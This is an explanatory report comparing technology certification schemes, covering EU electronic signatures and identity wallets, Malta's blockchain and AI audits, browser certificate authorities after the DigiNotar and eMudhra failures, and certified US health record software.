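By 2012 the European Commission had changed its mind about revising the law. In its impact assessment for a replacement, it reported that national supervision ranged from receiving a letter of notification to carrying out full, recurring audits. A relying party could hardly tell how closely a foreign provider was supervised. Governments had also used a clause that let them set extra conditions for signatures in the public sector. In one of the Commission's examples, a small Hungarian company bidding for a Portuguese public contract has its electronic signature refused and must send its bid on paper by courier. In a survey of small and medium-sized companies, only 11 per cent said they used electronic signatures of any tier across borders.

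Regulation 910/2014 on electronic identification and trust services, known as eIDAS, replaced the old Directive. Because it is a regulation, it applies directly in every member state, without national laws to restate it. The Directive ended on 1 July 2016, according to *EU Signature Directive* by RTR, the Austrian communications regulator.

eIDAS kept the three tiers but reversed the Directive's policy on market entry. A company that wants to offer qualified services must first have an accredited body assess it and send the report to the national supervisor. If the supervisor agrees, it grants qualified status and has the company entered on the country's *trusted list*, a public register that software can read. The company may begin only after its status appears there, and it must undergo a new audit at least every two years. Providers of ordinary signatures can still open without permission.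 A program that receives a signed contract can look up the signer's provider on the list, where previously the recipient might have had to research another country's supervision.

The Regulation also made room for *remote signing*, which needs no card reader. An advanced signature now has to come from data that the signer can use under sole control "with a high level of confidence", and a qualified provider may manage the signing key on the signer's behalf. The private key stays in protected hardware at the provider's data centre. The signer reads the document in an app and approves it, perhaps with a PIN and a fingerprint. The app or website sends the document's digest to the provider, where the hardware signs it and returns the signature. In 2012 the Commission had described remote signing as increasingly popular but not clearly covered by the existing framework, so a neutral law had in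 practice held back a newer method until legislators reworded it.

Remote signing also means that a thief has to defeat a login instead of obtaining a card and its PIN, and that the signer has to trust the provider's staff and machines. The audits therefore matter more than they did under the Directive. A break-in at the Dutch certification authority DigiNotar in 2011 had already given governments a reason to take supervision seriously.

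A qualified signature based on a certificate from one member state now counts as qualified in all the others, and a public body may not demand anything stronger from a foreign user of its online services. This removes the Hungarian company's legal difficulty, but its software still has to work with the Portuguese website.

These changes made the certified tier more uniform and easier to use. It is harder to establish whether they made signatures more reliable, because there appears to be no public comparison of how often people successfully forge qualified and ordinary signatures. There also appears to be no consistent EU-wide count of qualified signatures. The number of providers on the trusted lists is not a substitute, since a listed company may have a handful of customers or millions.

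### Identity cards, tax returns and legal duties

Without comparable figures, we can test national differences only roughly. In the early 2000s, the countries with many qualified certificates mostly had them because governments promoted them, and the obvious way to do so was to put a signing key on the national identity card.

Estonia went furthest in giving people the means to sign electronically. Kantara Initiative, a digital identity industry group, noted in an old, undated draft that more than 80 per cent of Estonians had the means to make digital signatures but had taken up signing much more slowly than expected. The card used for signing needed a reader, and for online logins it competed with the banks' own systems. Estonia has since become the usual European example of routine electronic signing, so the draft is evidence only about the early years. It does show that a government can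 give nearly everyone the means to sign electronically without getting them to do so.

Germany is the low-use case, and the researchers' forecast that the electronic identity card would bring critical mass was badly wrong. *Klappt das mit der digitalen Brieftasche?* (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, 2026) reports that use of the card's electronic functions always fell short of political expectations. That refers to identification, which people need more often than a qualified signature. If most cardholders rarely used the card to identify themselves, they could not have formed much of a habit of signing with it.

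Nearly every adult or employer deals with the tax office, but online tax filing helps the qualified tier only if the tax office asks for a qualified signature. Germany's filing portal, ELSTER, gives taxpayers its own free certificate. European rules on electronic invoices were similar. According to the Commission's review, a 2001 directive required companies to guarantee an invoice's origin and content, with an advanced signature as one option, and forbade member states to require that invoices be signed.

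Legal duties affect uptake more directly, because a company that must sign its tender in a certain way cannot win the contract without that signature. The procurement directives that entered into force in 2004 let each country decide which tier of signature to require, and the Commission warned that countries would design their systems around national products. Such a duty can raise uptake at home while making the same signature useless abroad, as happened to the company in the Hungarian example.

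Identity cards therefore look helpful but insufficient, and the effect of tax filing depends on which signature the tax office accepts. The Estonian and German cases suggest that people sign electronically when one easy method works for many of the things they already do. Two countries are too few to prove this, especially as Estonia is small and its government, banks and identity system developed together.

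The same evidence suggests that the qualified tier's problem was not simply the lack of an application. Online banking arrived within a few years of the Directive, with millions of users, valuable transactions and an obvious need for proof, but banks gave most households one-time passwords. The card-based tier failed as a general replacement for signing on paper, though it kept a smaller role where the law or a public body requires the equivalent of a handwritten signature. The failure did limited damage because everyone else could lawfully use something simpler. This also helps explain why European legislators repaired the tier, whereas Utah's repealed theirs.

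### Certified wallets

The 2024 revision of eIDAS, Regulation 2024/1183, is meant to give the technology both users and places to use it. Every member state must provide at least one European Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app that holds an identity card, driving licence and other documents. Wallets must also let private individuals make qualified signatures free of charge, although a country may limit this to non-professional use. People can choose whether to have a wallet, but many companies must accept it, and Heute's *EU-Ausweis und Brieftasche am Handy kommen 2027* (2026) gives 2027 as their deadline.

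In the insurer's terms, the law requires companies to pay their €50,000 before the first 10 per cent of customers arrive. But the duty concerns customers who identify themselves with the wallet, and a landlord can still insist on a lease signed in ink.

Member states must have their wallets certified, but the rules for certifying them are late. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened its *Public Consultation on the draft candidate EUDIW Certification scheme* (2026) on 2 April 2026. The draft covers the wallets and the national identity schemes behind them. In June ENISA was still developing the scheme and was helping governments build national certification schemes under a €1.6 million agreement with the Commission, according to Interoperable Europe's *ENISA advances certification work for EU Digital Identity Wallets* (2026).

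The wallets themselves are due by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in mid-September that three countries had delivered one and that the other 24 would miss the deadline. Romania had launched its ROWallet by the start of that month, according to Liang's *Europe’s digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (2026). In early December, Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, said that practically no country would be on time. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), which reported his remark, added that the Commission was still working on certification requirements. The two assessments may use different standards, since a government can release an app before anyone has certified it.

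Germany shows how that can happen. Its wallet, "d-you", is due on 2 January 2027. Leisegang (2026), in *Das sind die Hürden zum Start der digitalen Brieftasche „d‑you“*, reported in September that the federal cybersecurity office was still writing the technical guideline specifying what the wallet must do. The office said it could publish the guideline only once developers had finished the wallet, and planned a first version for the end of the year, days before the launch. The government had published the source code, but outside researchers could not yet test a released app. Testing against requirements this late can still expose a fault, but the developers will have little time to fix it, and ministers will be under pressure to go ahead. The government has said it might postpone the launch if security risks remain.

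The wallet's everyday uses are also arriving slowly. Payments were part of the original promise, but Mayo (2026), in *29. EUDIW hoists a red flag*, reports that they face delays while the European Payments Council develops a common framework. Mayo, a critic of the project, also doubts that the wallet can establish who is holding the phone, as opposed to whether the documents on it are genuine. For a signature, the holder's identity is the more important question, because a stolen phone may contain genuine documents. Germany's app will begin with only the digital identity card, so its first download figures will not show how many Germans want to sign with it.

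## A voluntary certificate with little demand: Malta's blockchain audits

European governments must certify their identity wallets, but the rules for doing so are late. Malta, by contrast, had a regulator, detailed guidelines and approved auditors for blockchain software within about a year of legislating. But few people outside the cryptocurrency business had to use the scheme, and there is little sign that many others wanted to.

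A *blockchain* is a record that many computers keep identical copies of and add to together, so no single participant can easily rewrite past entries. Lawyers often use the broader term *distributed ledger technology*, or DLT. A *smart contract* is a program stored on a blockchain that runs automatically when set conditions are met. For example, it might pay a seller once a parcel arrives. Mistakes in such a program are hard to correct after launch, and most users cannot read the code, so they have good reason to want an expert's opinion before using it.

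Malta passed three related laws in 2018. One created the regulator, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), and another introduced licences for crypto firms. The third, the Parliament of Malta's *Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services Act, 2018*, provided for certificates for the technology itself. Its schedule listed two kinds of "innovative technology arrangement". The first was software for distributed ledger technology (DLT), which "ordinarily, but not necessarily" uses a shared ledger, resists tampering and relies on cryptography. The second was smart contracts and related applications. Anything else was presumed ineligible, though the minister could add other kinds and an owner in doubt could ask the MDIA for a ruling.

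The Maltese law firm Gonzi & Associates calls this a "technology-neutral blockchain regulatory framework" in *Voluntary Certification*. It is neutral only in Reed's narrower sense. Public and private ledgers qualified equally, but a company that did the same job with an ordinary database could not apply.

### One ticketing system through the process

Suppose a company in Sliema has written a smart contract that sells concert tickets. The contract prevents buyers from reselling a ticket for more than its original price and automatically refunds them if the organiser cancels. The company wants a certificate before it launches.

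Draft guidelines that the MDIA (2018) published for consultation divide the process into two stages. In the first, the company pays €2,000 and submits a *blueprint*, a document describing the system's purpose, design, data sources, limitations and response to unexpected events. The company must specify in it what the certificate will and won't cover. Here it might explain that the resale rule runs on the blockchain, while news of a cancellation comes from the organiser's website. The MDIA reviews the papers and checks that the company's managers and any shareholder with more than 25 per cent are "fit and proper". If satisfied, it sends a letter of intent.

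In the second stage, the company hires a *systems auditor*, a firm that the MDIA has approved and that has no ties to the company. The auditor's experts read the code and check that it does what the blueprint describes. The Act requires "positive assurance", meaning the auditor must state outright that the system meets the standards rather than just report that nothing seemed wrong.

The ticketing system is not yet live, so it gets a *Type 1* audit, which examines its design and how the developers have implemented it. About six months after launch, it needs a *Type 2* audit, which also uses records from live operation to check that the controls work in practice. After that, it needs a Type 2 audit every year. A system that has already run for six months goes straight to Type 2.

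Both types follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work on matters other than past financial accounts. The standard covers the auditor's ethics, quality management and performance but nothing specific to software, so the MDIA had to write its own list of technical points for auditors to check.

The company pays €3,000 when it submits the audit report and €40,000 for the certificate, which lasts two years. If it updates its software four times in that period, its payments to the MDIA look like this:

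| Item | Fee |
|---|---|
| Application | €2,000 |
| First audit report | €3,000 |
| Certificate for two years | €40,000 |
| Two later audit reports | €6,000 |
| Four software changes | €4,000 |
| Total | €55,000 |

The MDIA proposed these fees in 2018. Gonzi & Associates list the same charges as payable for the application, first report, certificate and software changes. A company that sold 20,000 tickets a year would need to earn about €1.40 more on each to cover the MDIA's fees, and would also have to pay the auditor. Renewal would cost another €40,000.

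### Someone who can step in

The company must also have a registered *technical administrator* at all times. The Act requires the software to include features that let the administrator intervene if, for example, a fault starts sending refunds to the wrong people.

Many public blockchains are designed so that nobody has such power. Although the Act was written for this one technology, some of the best-known blockchains could not meet the requirement without becoming a different kind of system. The Act's conditional certificates helped only open, decentralised systems that needed more time to comply. In September 2018, two months after the Act became law, the MDIA proposed waiving the requirement where intervention was not feasible, as long as the certificate and the terms of service disclosed this.

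The MDIA's own rules added the *forensic node*, a secure store that records a system's inputs, outputs and other relevant behaviour as they happen. If a ticket buyer complained about a missing refund, an investigator could look up what information the smart contract had received and what it had done next. The records also give the auditor evidence for the Type 2 audit.

The company had to describe the system in plain English. If the code behaved differently, the description prevailed, which was an unusual protection for users. For example, a buyer who paid double for a resold ticket because of a bug could rely on the published price limit.

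The company gained less. Certification did not exempt it from any other law, and the Act contained nothing like the presumption that Utah attached to licensed digital signatures. Most of the benefit had to come from customers, investors or business partners who cared about the certificate.

### How many systems got a certificate

There appears to be no published count of the arrangements the MDIA certified. The Act required it to keep a public register on its website, but its *Recognitions* page describes the available categories without naming a certified system. The MDIA lists certificates awarded to auditors and arrangements among the documents it holds, but this shows only that it had a file for them. The MDIA's *Annual Report 2022* covers scholarships, AI grants and laptops for 2,300 low-income households, but does not give the number of certificates.

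The number of auditors is easier to establish. The MDIA announced Fact Technologies as its fifth approved systems auditor. The earlier ones included the accountancy firms KPMG, PwC and BDO, according to MaltaToday's *DELTA Summit*. The total of five does not show the uptake of certificates.

The MDIA's accounts offer indirect evidence. Its own operations brought in €108,500 in 2021, about 5 per cent of its revenue, and €20,000 in 2022, less than 1 per cent. The rest came from a state subvention of about €2.15 million in 2021 and €2.4 million in 2022, and from €600,000 in other grants in 2022.

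Even these small sums were not all certification fees, because auditors and technical administrators also paid to register and had to renew every two years. *BDO Malta granted Systems Auditor licence by the MDIA* (The Malta Independent, May 2019) reported that BDO was among the first auditors, so the early registrations would have come up for renewal in 2021. If four firms renewed at the proposed €15,000 each, they accounted for €60,000 of that year's income.

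The accounts suggest an upper limit on the number of certificates. At the full price of €40,000, the income for 2021 could have included fees for at most two new or renewed certificates, and the income for 2022 could have included none. Discounts would raise the limit, and the MDIA had considered rebates for start-ups. The limit would also change if the MDIA spread each fee over a certificate's two years, although the accounts show deferred income only from grants. Certificates that companies obtained in 2019 or 2020 and let lapse would not appear in these figures. The figures are consistent with a few certificates or none, but probably not with a busy scheme.

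Without a list of certified systems, the scheme's uptake and the assurance it provides are both hard to measure. An auditor who reads the code closely may well find serious faults, but much of the audit compared the system with its owner's description. A system that faithfully carried out a bad idea could therefore pass, as could a well-built system with modest aims.

### The audits that crypto firms had to have

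Systems auditors also did mandatory audits, because any business that wanted a crypto licence under the Virtual Financial Assets Act, another of the 2018 laws, had to have a systems audit. The Malta Financial Services Authority, the country's financial regulator, imposed this requirement and decided whether to grant the licence. The MDIA supplied the auditors and the audit rules.

The two routes are easy to confuse because the same firms carried out the same types of audit. At a blockchain conference, the MDIA's chief executive, Stephen McCarthy, said that owners of non-financial software could submit it voluntarily, while financial software came under the financial regulator's rules. According to the Malta Employers' Association, the MDIA's remit excluded applications connected with activities that another authority licensed, such as finance or gambling. This apparently meant that a cryptocurrency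 exchange could not apply for a certificate, although the ticketing company could.

Crypto firms' difficulties in getting or keeping a licence are therefore weak evidence about the voluntary certificate. A firm with sound software could still fail because of its finances or managers. A compulsory audit shows that a firm wanted a licence, but not whether it would have paid for an audit otherwise.

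From January 2024 the financial regulator required a general IT audit instead of the systems audit. Crypto firms, which had been the main group with a legal reason to hire a systems auditor, no longer had that reason.

### From blockchain to AI and everything else

By then the MDIA had been widening its scope for years. In October 2019 it published guidelines for certifying AI systems. *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) describes them as the first such national framework that a public authority had put into practice.

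The guidelines define AI loosely. A system qualifies if its logic depends on underlying data and it has at least one of four listed abilities. One of these, predicting or approximating results for new inputs, is broad enough to include a simple formula that estimates ticket sales from last year's figures. The broad definition did little harm because the scheme was voluntary, but a compulsory scheme with the same definition would have covered a lot of ordinary software.

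The AI programme kept the blueprint, the auditors, the technical administrator and the forensic node, and added a *harness*, a safeguard that monitors the system's inputs and outputs. Suppose the Sliema company uses AI to set ticket prices and states in its blueprint that they will stay between €20 and €80. If the system proposes €800, the harness detects the breach and responds as the blueprint specifies, perhaps by blocking the price. The forensic node records what happened, and the technical administrator can restore an earlier version of the model. The guidelines also list 63 controls for testing principles such as fairness and the prevention of harm. Applicants may leave out controls that do not apply but must justify each omission.

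In 2020 a legal notice extended the scheme to critical software. MaltaCEOs' *How MDIA's certification can give you peace of mind about your technology* quotes the definition, which covers systems whose failure or misuse could cause loss of life, serious harm to people's rights, or significant damage to property or the environment. The scheme had previously covered software based on how it worked, but this category was defined by potential harm.

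The last step was MDIA's *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework* (2023), issued on 22 December 2023, days before the crypto firms' audit duty ended. The MDIA's *DLT* page presents it as the successor to the voluntary scheme of 2018. Any digital product can enter, because alongside cloud computing, connected devices, AI and DLT there is a general category for everything else. The framework has four levels:

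| Level | Who assesses the product | What the applicant receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The applicant, by questionnaire | An acknowledgement |
| 1 | Usually a technical expert, during a development programme | A mark of credit |
| 2 | A technical expert, through interviews and evidence | A mark of credit |
| 3 | A systems auditor, under ISAE 3000 | A certificate |

This resembles the arrangement Koops recommended, with a general rule about who may apply and separate, revisable lists of controls for each technology. It is also less demanding in places, since a technical administrator is no longer required by default and systems auditors need not carry out the security testing expected of them under the older scheme. Applicants choose which of five themes the assessment will cover: accountability, availability, confidentiality, integrity and privacy. The MDIA can reject a choice that doesn't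 suit the risks. Customers still need to check which themes were assessed, because a product assessed only for availability may be reliably online but protect personal data poorly.

### The designers' case for voluntary certification

Ellul chaired the MDIA and McCarthy was its chief executive when they defended the scheme in a 2021 paper. Two of their co-authors worked for KPMG, one of the approved auditors, so the paper was written by people with a stake in the system. It is still the fullest explanation of why Malta made certification voluntary.

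They argue that governments should regulate activities rather than technologies. An insurer that discriminates does the same harm whether an employee, a conventional program or an AI system made the decision, so the duty not to discriminate belongs in insurance law. A law aimed at AI would not cover discrimination by employees, and it would burden harmless products, such as a program that learns when a household sleeps in order to save energy. It would also cause endless disputes over which software counted as AI.

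Sector regulators, however, rarely have the staff to examine complicated software. Ellul and colleagues therefore recommend one national technology regulator that offers certification to anyone who wants it. A financial, health or transport regulator can then make it compulsory for the uses it considers risky. This concentrates scarce expertise in one place and spares the makers of low-risk products the expense.

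The paper gives two Maltese examples of such a mandate: the crypto firms' audit and the audit that the health authority required for the national COVID-19 contact-tracing app. The authors admit that their model does not settle who should impose a mandate on something like a large social media platform, which may look harmless but affect all of society.

Their objection to regulating AI as a single category is reasonable, but the model has a practical weakness. The technology regulator pays to maintain guidelines and auditors, while other regulators decide whether anyone needs them. Those regulators may have no interest in the scheme or may find a cheaper way to meet their needs. In January 2024 the financial regulator withdrew the more important of the two mandates, and the MDIA's framework remained voluntary unless another body required it.

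### Why so few applied

European law came too late to be the main cause of the low demand. An EU regulation on crypto-assets, adopted in 2023, replaced much of Malta's national licensing system, and Camilleri Preziosi's *The Markets In Crypto-Assets Act (Fees) Regulations* (2024) reported the first rules under the new Maltese law that December. The new laws probably explain why the financial regulator changed its audit requirements, but not why demand for certificates of non-financial software was low several years earlier.

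Malta's reputation may have mattered more, since people who distrust a country have little reason to value its certificates. In June 2021 the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, put Malta on its "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring, where it stayed for a year. But the voluntary scheme was already nearly three years old when Malta was listed, and doubts about money laundering would presumably have deterred financial firms first.

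The fall in the crypto market can explain the MDIA's slow start, but not the lack of any clear revival afterwards. Bitcoin lost more than four-fifths of its value between December 2017 and December 2018, and the MDIA opened towards the end of that slump. Many start-ups that might have applied would have run out of money. Prices reached record highs in 2021, yet the MDIA's accounts for that year suggest it issued very few certificates, if any.

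Cost was an obstacle for small companies. The MDIA's interest in rebates suggests it knew this, and the later framework's questionnaires and lighter reviews are easier to attempt than a full audit. Still, a company with many customers could afford €55,000 over two years if the certificate brought in business. Lower fees would have attracted more applicants only if the certificate was worth something to them.

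The absence of a mandate explains the low demand better than any of these, although the case is circumstantial without figures for voluntary certificates and compulsory audits. Crypto firms had audits because they could not get a licence without one. The ticketing company could sell tickets with or without a certificate, and its customers had probably never heard of the MDIA. The scheme's scope reduced demand further. The voluntary certificate seems to have been closed to finance, where blockchain software handled the most money and a fault could cost users their savings. That left non-financial projects, a much smaller group, whose customers could often judge the service by using it.

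## When someone can refuse the uncertified: website certificates and health record software

Malta's auditors had steady work only while a regulator refused licences to crypto firms without a systems audit. Two other technology-specific schemes had much stronger backing. Almost every website needs a certificate from a certification authority that browser makers have approved. The US government paid doctors and hospitals to use certified electronic health records, then cut its payments to those that did not. Both schemes reached most of their market, but bad certificates were discovered in very different ways.

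### How browsers choose whom to trust

A website certificate works like the furniture maker's certificate in Utah, but it ties a public key to a web address instead of a person. When a customer opens her bank's page, her browser checks that the certificate matches the address, that the bank's server holds the private key, and that a chain of signatures leads to an authority the browser trusts. The chain starts with a *root* certificate, which the browser maker includes in a built-in list called a root store. The root usually signs *intermediate* certificates, whose keys sign the certificates of individual websites.

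Most authorities on the list can issue a certificate for any web address, so one careless authority endangers every website. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, run the main programmes for deciding who gets on the list. An authority has to satisfy all four, because an online shop cannot use a certificate that one popular browser rejects.

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), for example, requires an authority to follow the Baseline Requirements, a rulebook that authorities and browser makers write together in an industry group, the CA/Browser Forum. The rulebook covers, among other things, how to check that an applicant controls an address and how quickly to revoke a certificate after a key leaks. An outside auditor must examine the authority at least once a year, without gaps, from the creation of its root key until the key is destroyed or removed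 from the list. The authority must also report every failure publicly, however minor. Even then, Google keeps a root only if its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk.

Visitors to a site without an acceptable certificate see a warning or an error page. Since 2018 Chrome has also labelled pages that use no encryption "Not secure". In terms of the lock example, the benefit B is very large and the cost is close to zero, because the non-profit authority Let's Encrypt has issued free certificates automatically since 2015. Chrome users now load roughly 95 per cent of pages over encrypted connections, according to Google. The warnings and the free certificates arrived together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

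That figure measures uptake. An ordinary certificate shows only that the site's operator controls the address, which is less assurance than many shoppers suppose. A fraudster who registers a misspelt version of a bank's address can get a valid certificate for it. A certificate's reliability also depends on the authority that issued it.

### What DigiNotar's auditors had examined

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that began in 1998 as a venture of notaries, sold website certificates, qualified certificates for electronic signatures, and certificates for government systems. On 1 November 2010, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar's "management system for issuance of certificates" met two European standards. This certification was valid for three years, subject to yearly checks.

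*Evaluatie PKI* (IJzinga and Vlug, 2012), a review for the Dutch government, explains that a "management system" audit checked whether managers had policies, processes and internal checks under control. A full IT audit would also have tested how well the technical defences worked. Auditors of Dutch certificate authorities sometimes looked at a firewall's settings, but they did not have to do so systematically. The standard for qualified certificates described security in abstract terms and did not require regular penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in.

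Until January 2011, OPTA, the telecoms regulator that supervised qualified certificates, had the equivalent of 0.3 full-time staff assigned to the job. It relied on the auditor's statement when it registered certificate authorities. According to *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a review of the government's response, every public body involved trusted the auditor, which was itself accredited.

### From the first break-in to bankruptcy

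*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of the Dutch security firm Fox-IT, reconstructs the attack. On 17 June 2011 an intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers, which ran outdated software according to the firm's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011). By 1 July the intruder had tunnelled through other machines to the servers that issued certificates. Those servers stood in a physically well-protected room, but staff could reach them over the internal network. They all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single weak password gave access to all of them.

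The intruder issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Fox-IT identified 531, with names such as Google, Skype, Mozilla and the CIA. DigiNotar had an automated test that compared issued certificates with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, it exposed the first batch. By 27 July DigiNotar had revoked 332 false certificates and received an outside security firm's report. The company did not tell the browser makers, its auditor or the regulator.

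DigiNotar had missed a certificate valid for every address ending in google.com, because its systems held no record of it. Browsers can check with an authority's server whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's server returned "good" for any serial number it did not recognise.

From 4 August someone used this certificate on a large scale against people in Iran. The attacker probably corrupted the directories that translate web addresses into server numbers, which sent people looking for Gmail to an impostor site. The site presented DigiNotar's certificate, and most browsers accepted it, so the attacker could read email and collect passwords. Requests to check the certificate came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran, but that is only a rough guide to how many people the attack affected.

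On 28 August an Iranian Gmail user posted a warning from his browser, Chrome, on a Google help forum. Chrome runs an extra check on the certificates of Google's own sites. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day.

Mozilla removed DigiNotar from its list within days. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives as one reason that DigiNotar had known for six weeks about false certificates, including some for Mozilla's own browser add-ons site, without telling Mozilla. Even after the root was removed, another authority's signature could still make a DigiNotar certificate valid, so on 6 September Mozilla (2011) added the root and several intermediates to a list of certificates that Firefox would always reject.

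Mozilla had agreed to the Dutch government's request to exempt its own certificates, according to the announcement quoted on Launchpad, a site for software developers. The government gave up the exemption after Fox-IT found that the intruder had also reached the servers for those certificates. It also arranged for Microsoft to delay the relevant update in the Netherlands, because courts, tax officials and customs at the port of Rotterdam depended on DigiNotar. OPTA ended the company's registration on 14 September, and a court declared it bankrupt six days later.

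### Why the audits missed it

Both kinds of decoupling described by Cihon and colleagues seem to have occurred. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer security forum, reported OPTA's conclusion that DigiNotar had broken the standard on quite a few points, so the certificate was wrong by its own criteria. IJzinga and Vlug show that the criteria were also too weak for their purpose. The confidential audit reports listed only deviations, so their readers could not tell whether the auditors had approved the weak defences or never examined them. It is therefore unclear how much each kind of decoupling contributed.

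Requiring penetration tests might not have been enough. Prins mentions that another security firm already ran them regularly for DigiNotar.

Schultze (2011) asked on Mozilla's security mailing list, in *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, whether Mozilla should keep accepting PricewaterhouseCoopers' audits. One participant proposed suspending an auditor for six months the first time a client suffered a break-in and for life the third time. Another objected that outsiders could never check an auditor's work because only other auditors understood it. The Dutch accreditation council reviewed the auditor's status and left it in place.

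In the same discussion, Florian Weimer, a security specialist, made the more useful suggestion that authorities publish every certificate they issue, so that the owners of important websites could look for false ones themselves. The head of a rival authority replied that authorities would probably refuse to disclose who their customers were.

### Logs that anyone can read

Browser makers later required much of what Weimer had asked for, under the name Certificate Transparency. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to a public log. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp as a promise to add the entry to the log, and the authority includes the timestamp in the final certificate. Chrome, Safari, Edge and Firefox reject certificates without acceptable timestamps.

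Log operators must not be able to remove an embarrassing entry. Their software therefore computes a digest of every certificate, combines the digests in pairs, computes a digest of each pair, and repeats this until one digest remains. Changing or deleting any old entry would change that final digest, which outsiders have already recorded. Checking that a certificate is in the log requires only one extra digest for each round of pairing, or about 30 for a log of a billion certificates.

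Suppose an intruder at a certificate authority issues a certificate for a bank in Utrecht. The main browsers will reject the certificate unless it is logged, and if it is logged, the bank's monitoring software can find the entry, which the bank never requested, perhaps within hours. In the DigiNotar case, Google would not have needed to wait for a worried customer to report the problem.

The logs do not prevent false certificates, and they help only if someone monitors them. They record which certificates an authority has issued but not how well it protects its keys. A case from October 2026 shows why that omission matters.

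### eMudhra's recoverable keys

On 17 October 2026 a researcher called Wayne told browser makers that he had the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. As proof, he used each key to sign the message "We have a problem here". Private keys are safe only if software picks them at random from an enormous range, but eMudhra had created these with almost no randomness.

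According to the disclosure page, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), anyone could have recovered the private keys for eMudhra's intermediate certificates since April 2025 and used them to impersonate any website. Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates on the day of the report, Apple followed two days later, and Microsoft a day after Apple. *Browsers Block eMudhra Intermediate CAs Over Recoverable Private Keys* (Arghire, 2026) confirms that the browser makers were blocking all eight certificates.

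The logs limited the damage. They contained no certificates from these intermediates for the period in question, so an attacker could not have used such a certificate against a browser that requires logging. Many other programs do not require it, and nobody can rule out attacks on them.

Google then removed one of eMudhra's two roots from Chrome. EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026) reports the company's first estimate that customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates. eMudhra announced that it would leave the global website certificate business, but Chrome would still stop accepting new certificates under the remaining root. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) explains that the company had not convincingly shown that its other keys were safe. The public incident file, Mozilla's *eMudhra*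 (2026), was still open on 10 November.

The response was faster than in the DigiNotar case, but detection was not. The weak keys existed for about eighteen months, long enough for at least one annual audit if eMudhra kept to Chrome's schedule. As in 2011, an outsider found the fault. Browser makers have become very good at acting on evidence of a failure, but audits still give only limited assurance that no failure exists.

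### Paying for certified health records

American doctors and hospitals were slow to replace paper records. A private body had certified record software since 2006, but that did little to persuade doctors to buy it. In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which offered money to doctors and hospitals that made "meaningful use" of certified software. A federal office wrote the criteria, and accredited laboratories and authorised certification bodies tested products against them.

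A doctor could receive up to $44,000 over five years from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, or up to $63,750 over six years from Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. Hospitals could get millions. Altogether the government paid out more than $35 billion. From 2015 Medicare reduced its payments to doctors and hospitals that had not complied.

Under the Act, doctors had to use the software as well as buy it. In the first stage, for example, a doctor had to send more than 40 per cent of eligible prescriptions electronically. But doctors mostly reported these figures themselves, and the government relied on the certificate as evidence of the software's quality.

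Uptake rose sharply. Jha and colleagues (2009), in *Use of Electronic Health Records in U.S. Hospitals*, found that about 9 per cent of hospitals had at least a basic system. DesRoches and colleagues (2008), in *Electronic Health Records in Ambulatory Care*, found the same for 17 per cent of doctors. Later federal surveys give these comparisons:

| | At least a basic system, 2008 | At least a basic system, 2015 | A certified system, 2015 |
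|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 9% | 84% | 96% |
| Office-based doctors | 17% | 54% | 78% |

The certified share is higher because a practice could own certified software without using all the functions that the surveys counted as basic.

Some of this growth would have happened anyway, as computers became cheaper and younger doctors took over practices. To account for this, *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) compares eligible hospitals with those the Act left out, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. After the payments began, the yearly increase in adoption rose from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points among eligible hospitals and from 0.1 to 3.3 among the others. Subtracting the second change from the first gives an estimated effect of nearly 8 percentage points a year. The two groups do different work, so the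 estimate is not exact, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

### Sixteen drug codes

Electronic prescribing software needs to identify each drug by a standard code so that the pharmacy's computer reads it correctly. To be certified, a product had to be able to use the full national list of codes, but the laboratory tested this with a small set of drugs that the makers knew in advance.

The US Department of Justice alleged that eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, typed the sixteen codes needed for the test directly into its software instead of building the function. The software passed the test, but according to the government it also failed to record users' actions accurately, did not always check reliably for dangerous combinations of drugs, and made it hard for customers to move their data to another vendor. Customers had claimed federal payments without knowing that their software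 did not qualify.

Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked on the product for New York City, uncovered this, not the laboratory or Medicare. He sued on the government's behalf in 2015. In May 2017 eClinicalWorks and three of its founders agreed to pay almost $155 million, without admitting liability. The settlement also covered alleged kickbacks to customers who promoted the product. The company had to give customers free corrected versions and submit to five years of outside oversight.

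The case shows how a published test can lose its value. A dishonest vendor passed as well as a careful one, and spent less. The certificate was worth tens of thousands of dollars to every doctor who bought the product, so the benefit of certification (B) was large enough to tempt vendors to risk cheating.

### Were the certified products any good?

One fraud does not show that most certified products were bad. The wider evidence is mixed, and too few uncertified products remain for comparison.

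Certification of health record software is weakest on usability. Vendors had to report how they involved users in the design and had to test the product with users. Ratwani and colleagues (2015), in *Electronic Health Record Vendor Adherence to Usability Certification Requirements and Testing Standards*, read the reports of 41 certified vendors and found that a third had not stated their design process as required, and 63 per cent had tested with fewer than the recommended fifteen people. When Melnick and colleagues (2020) asked US doctors to rate their record systems on a standard usability scale, the average was about 46 out of 100, compared with 68 for products in other industries.

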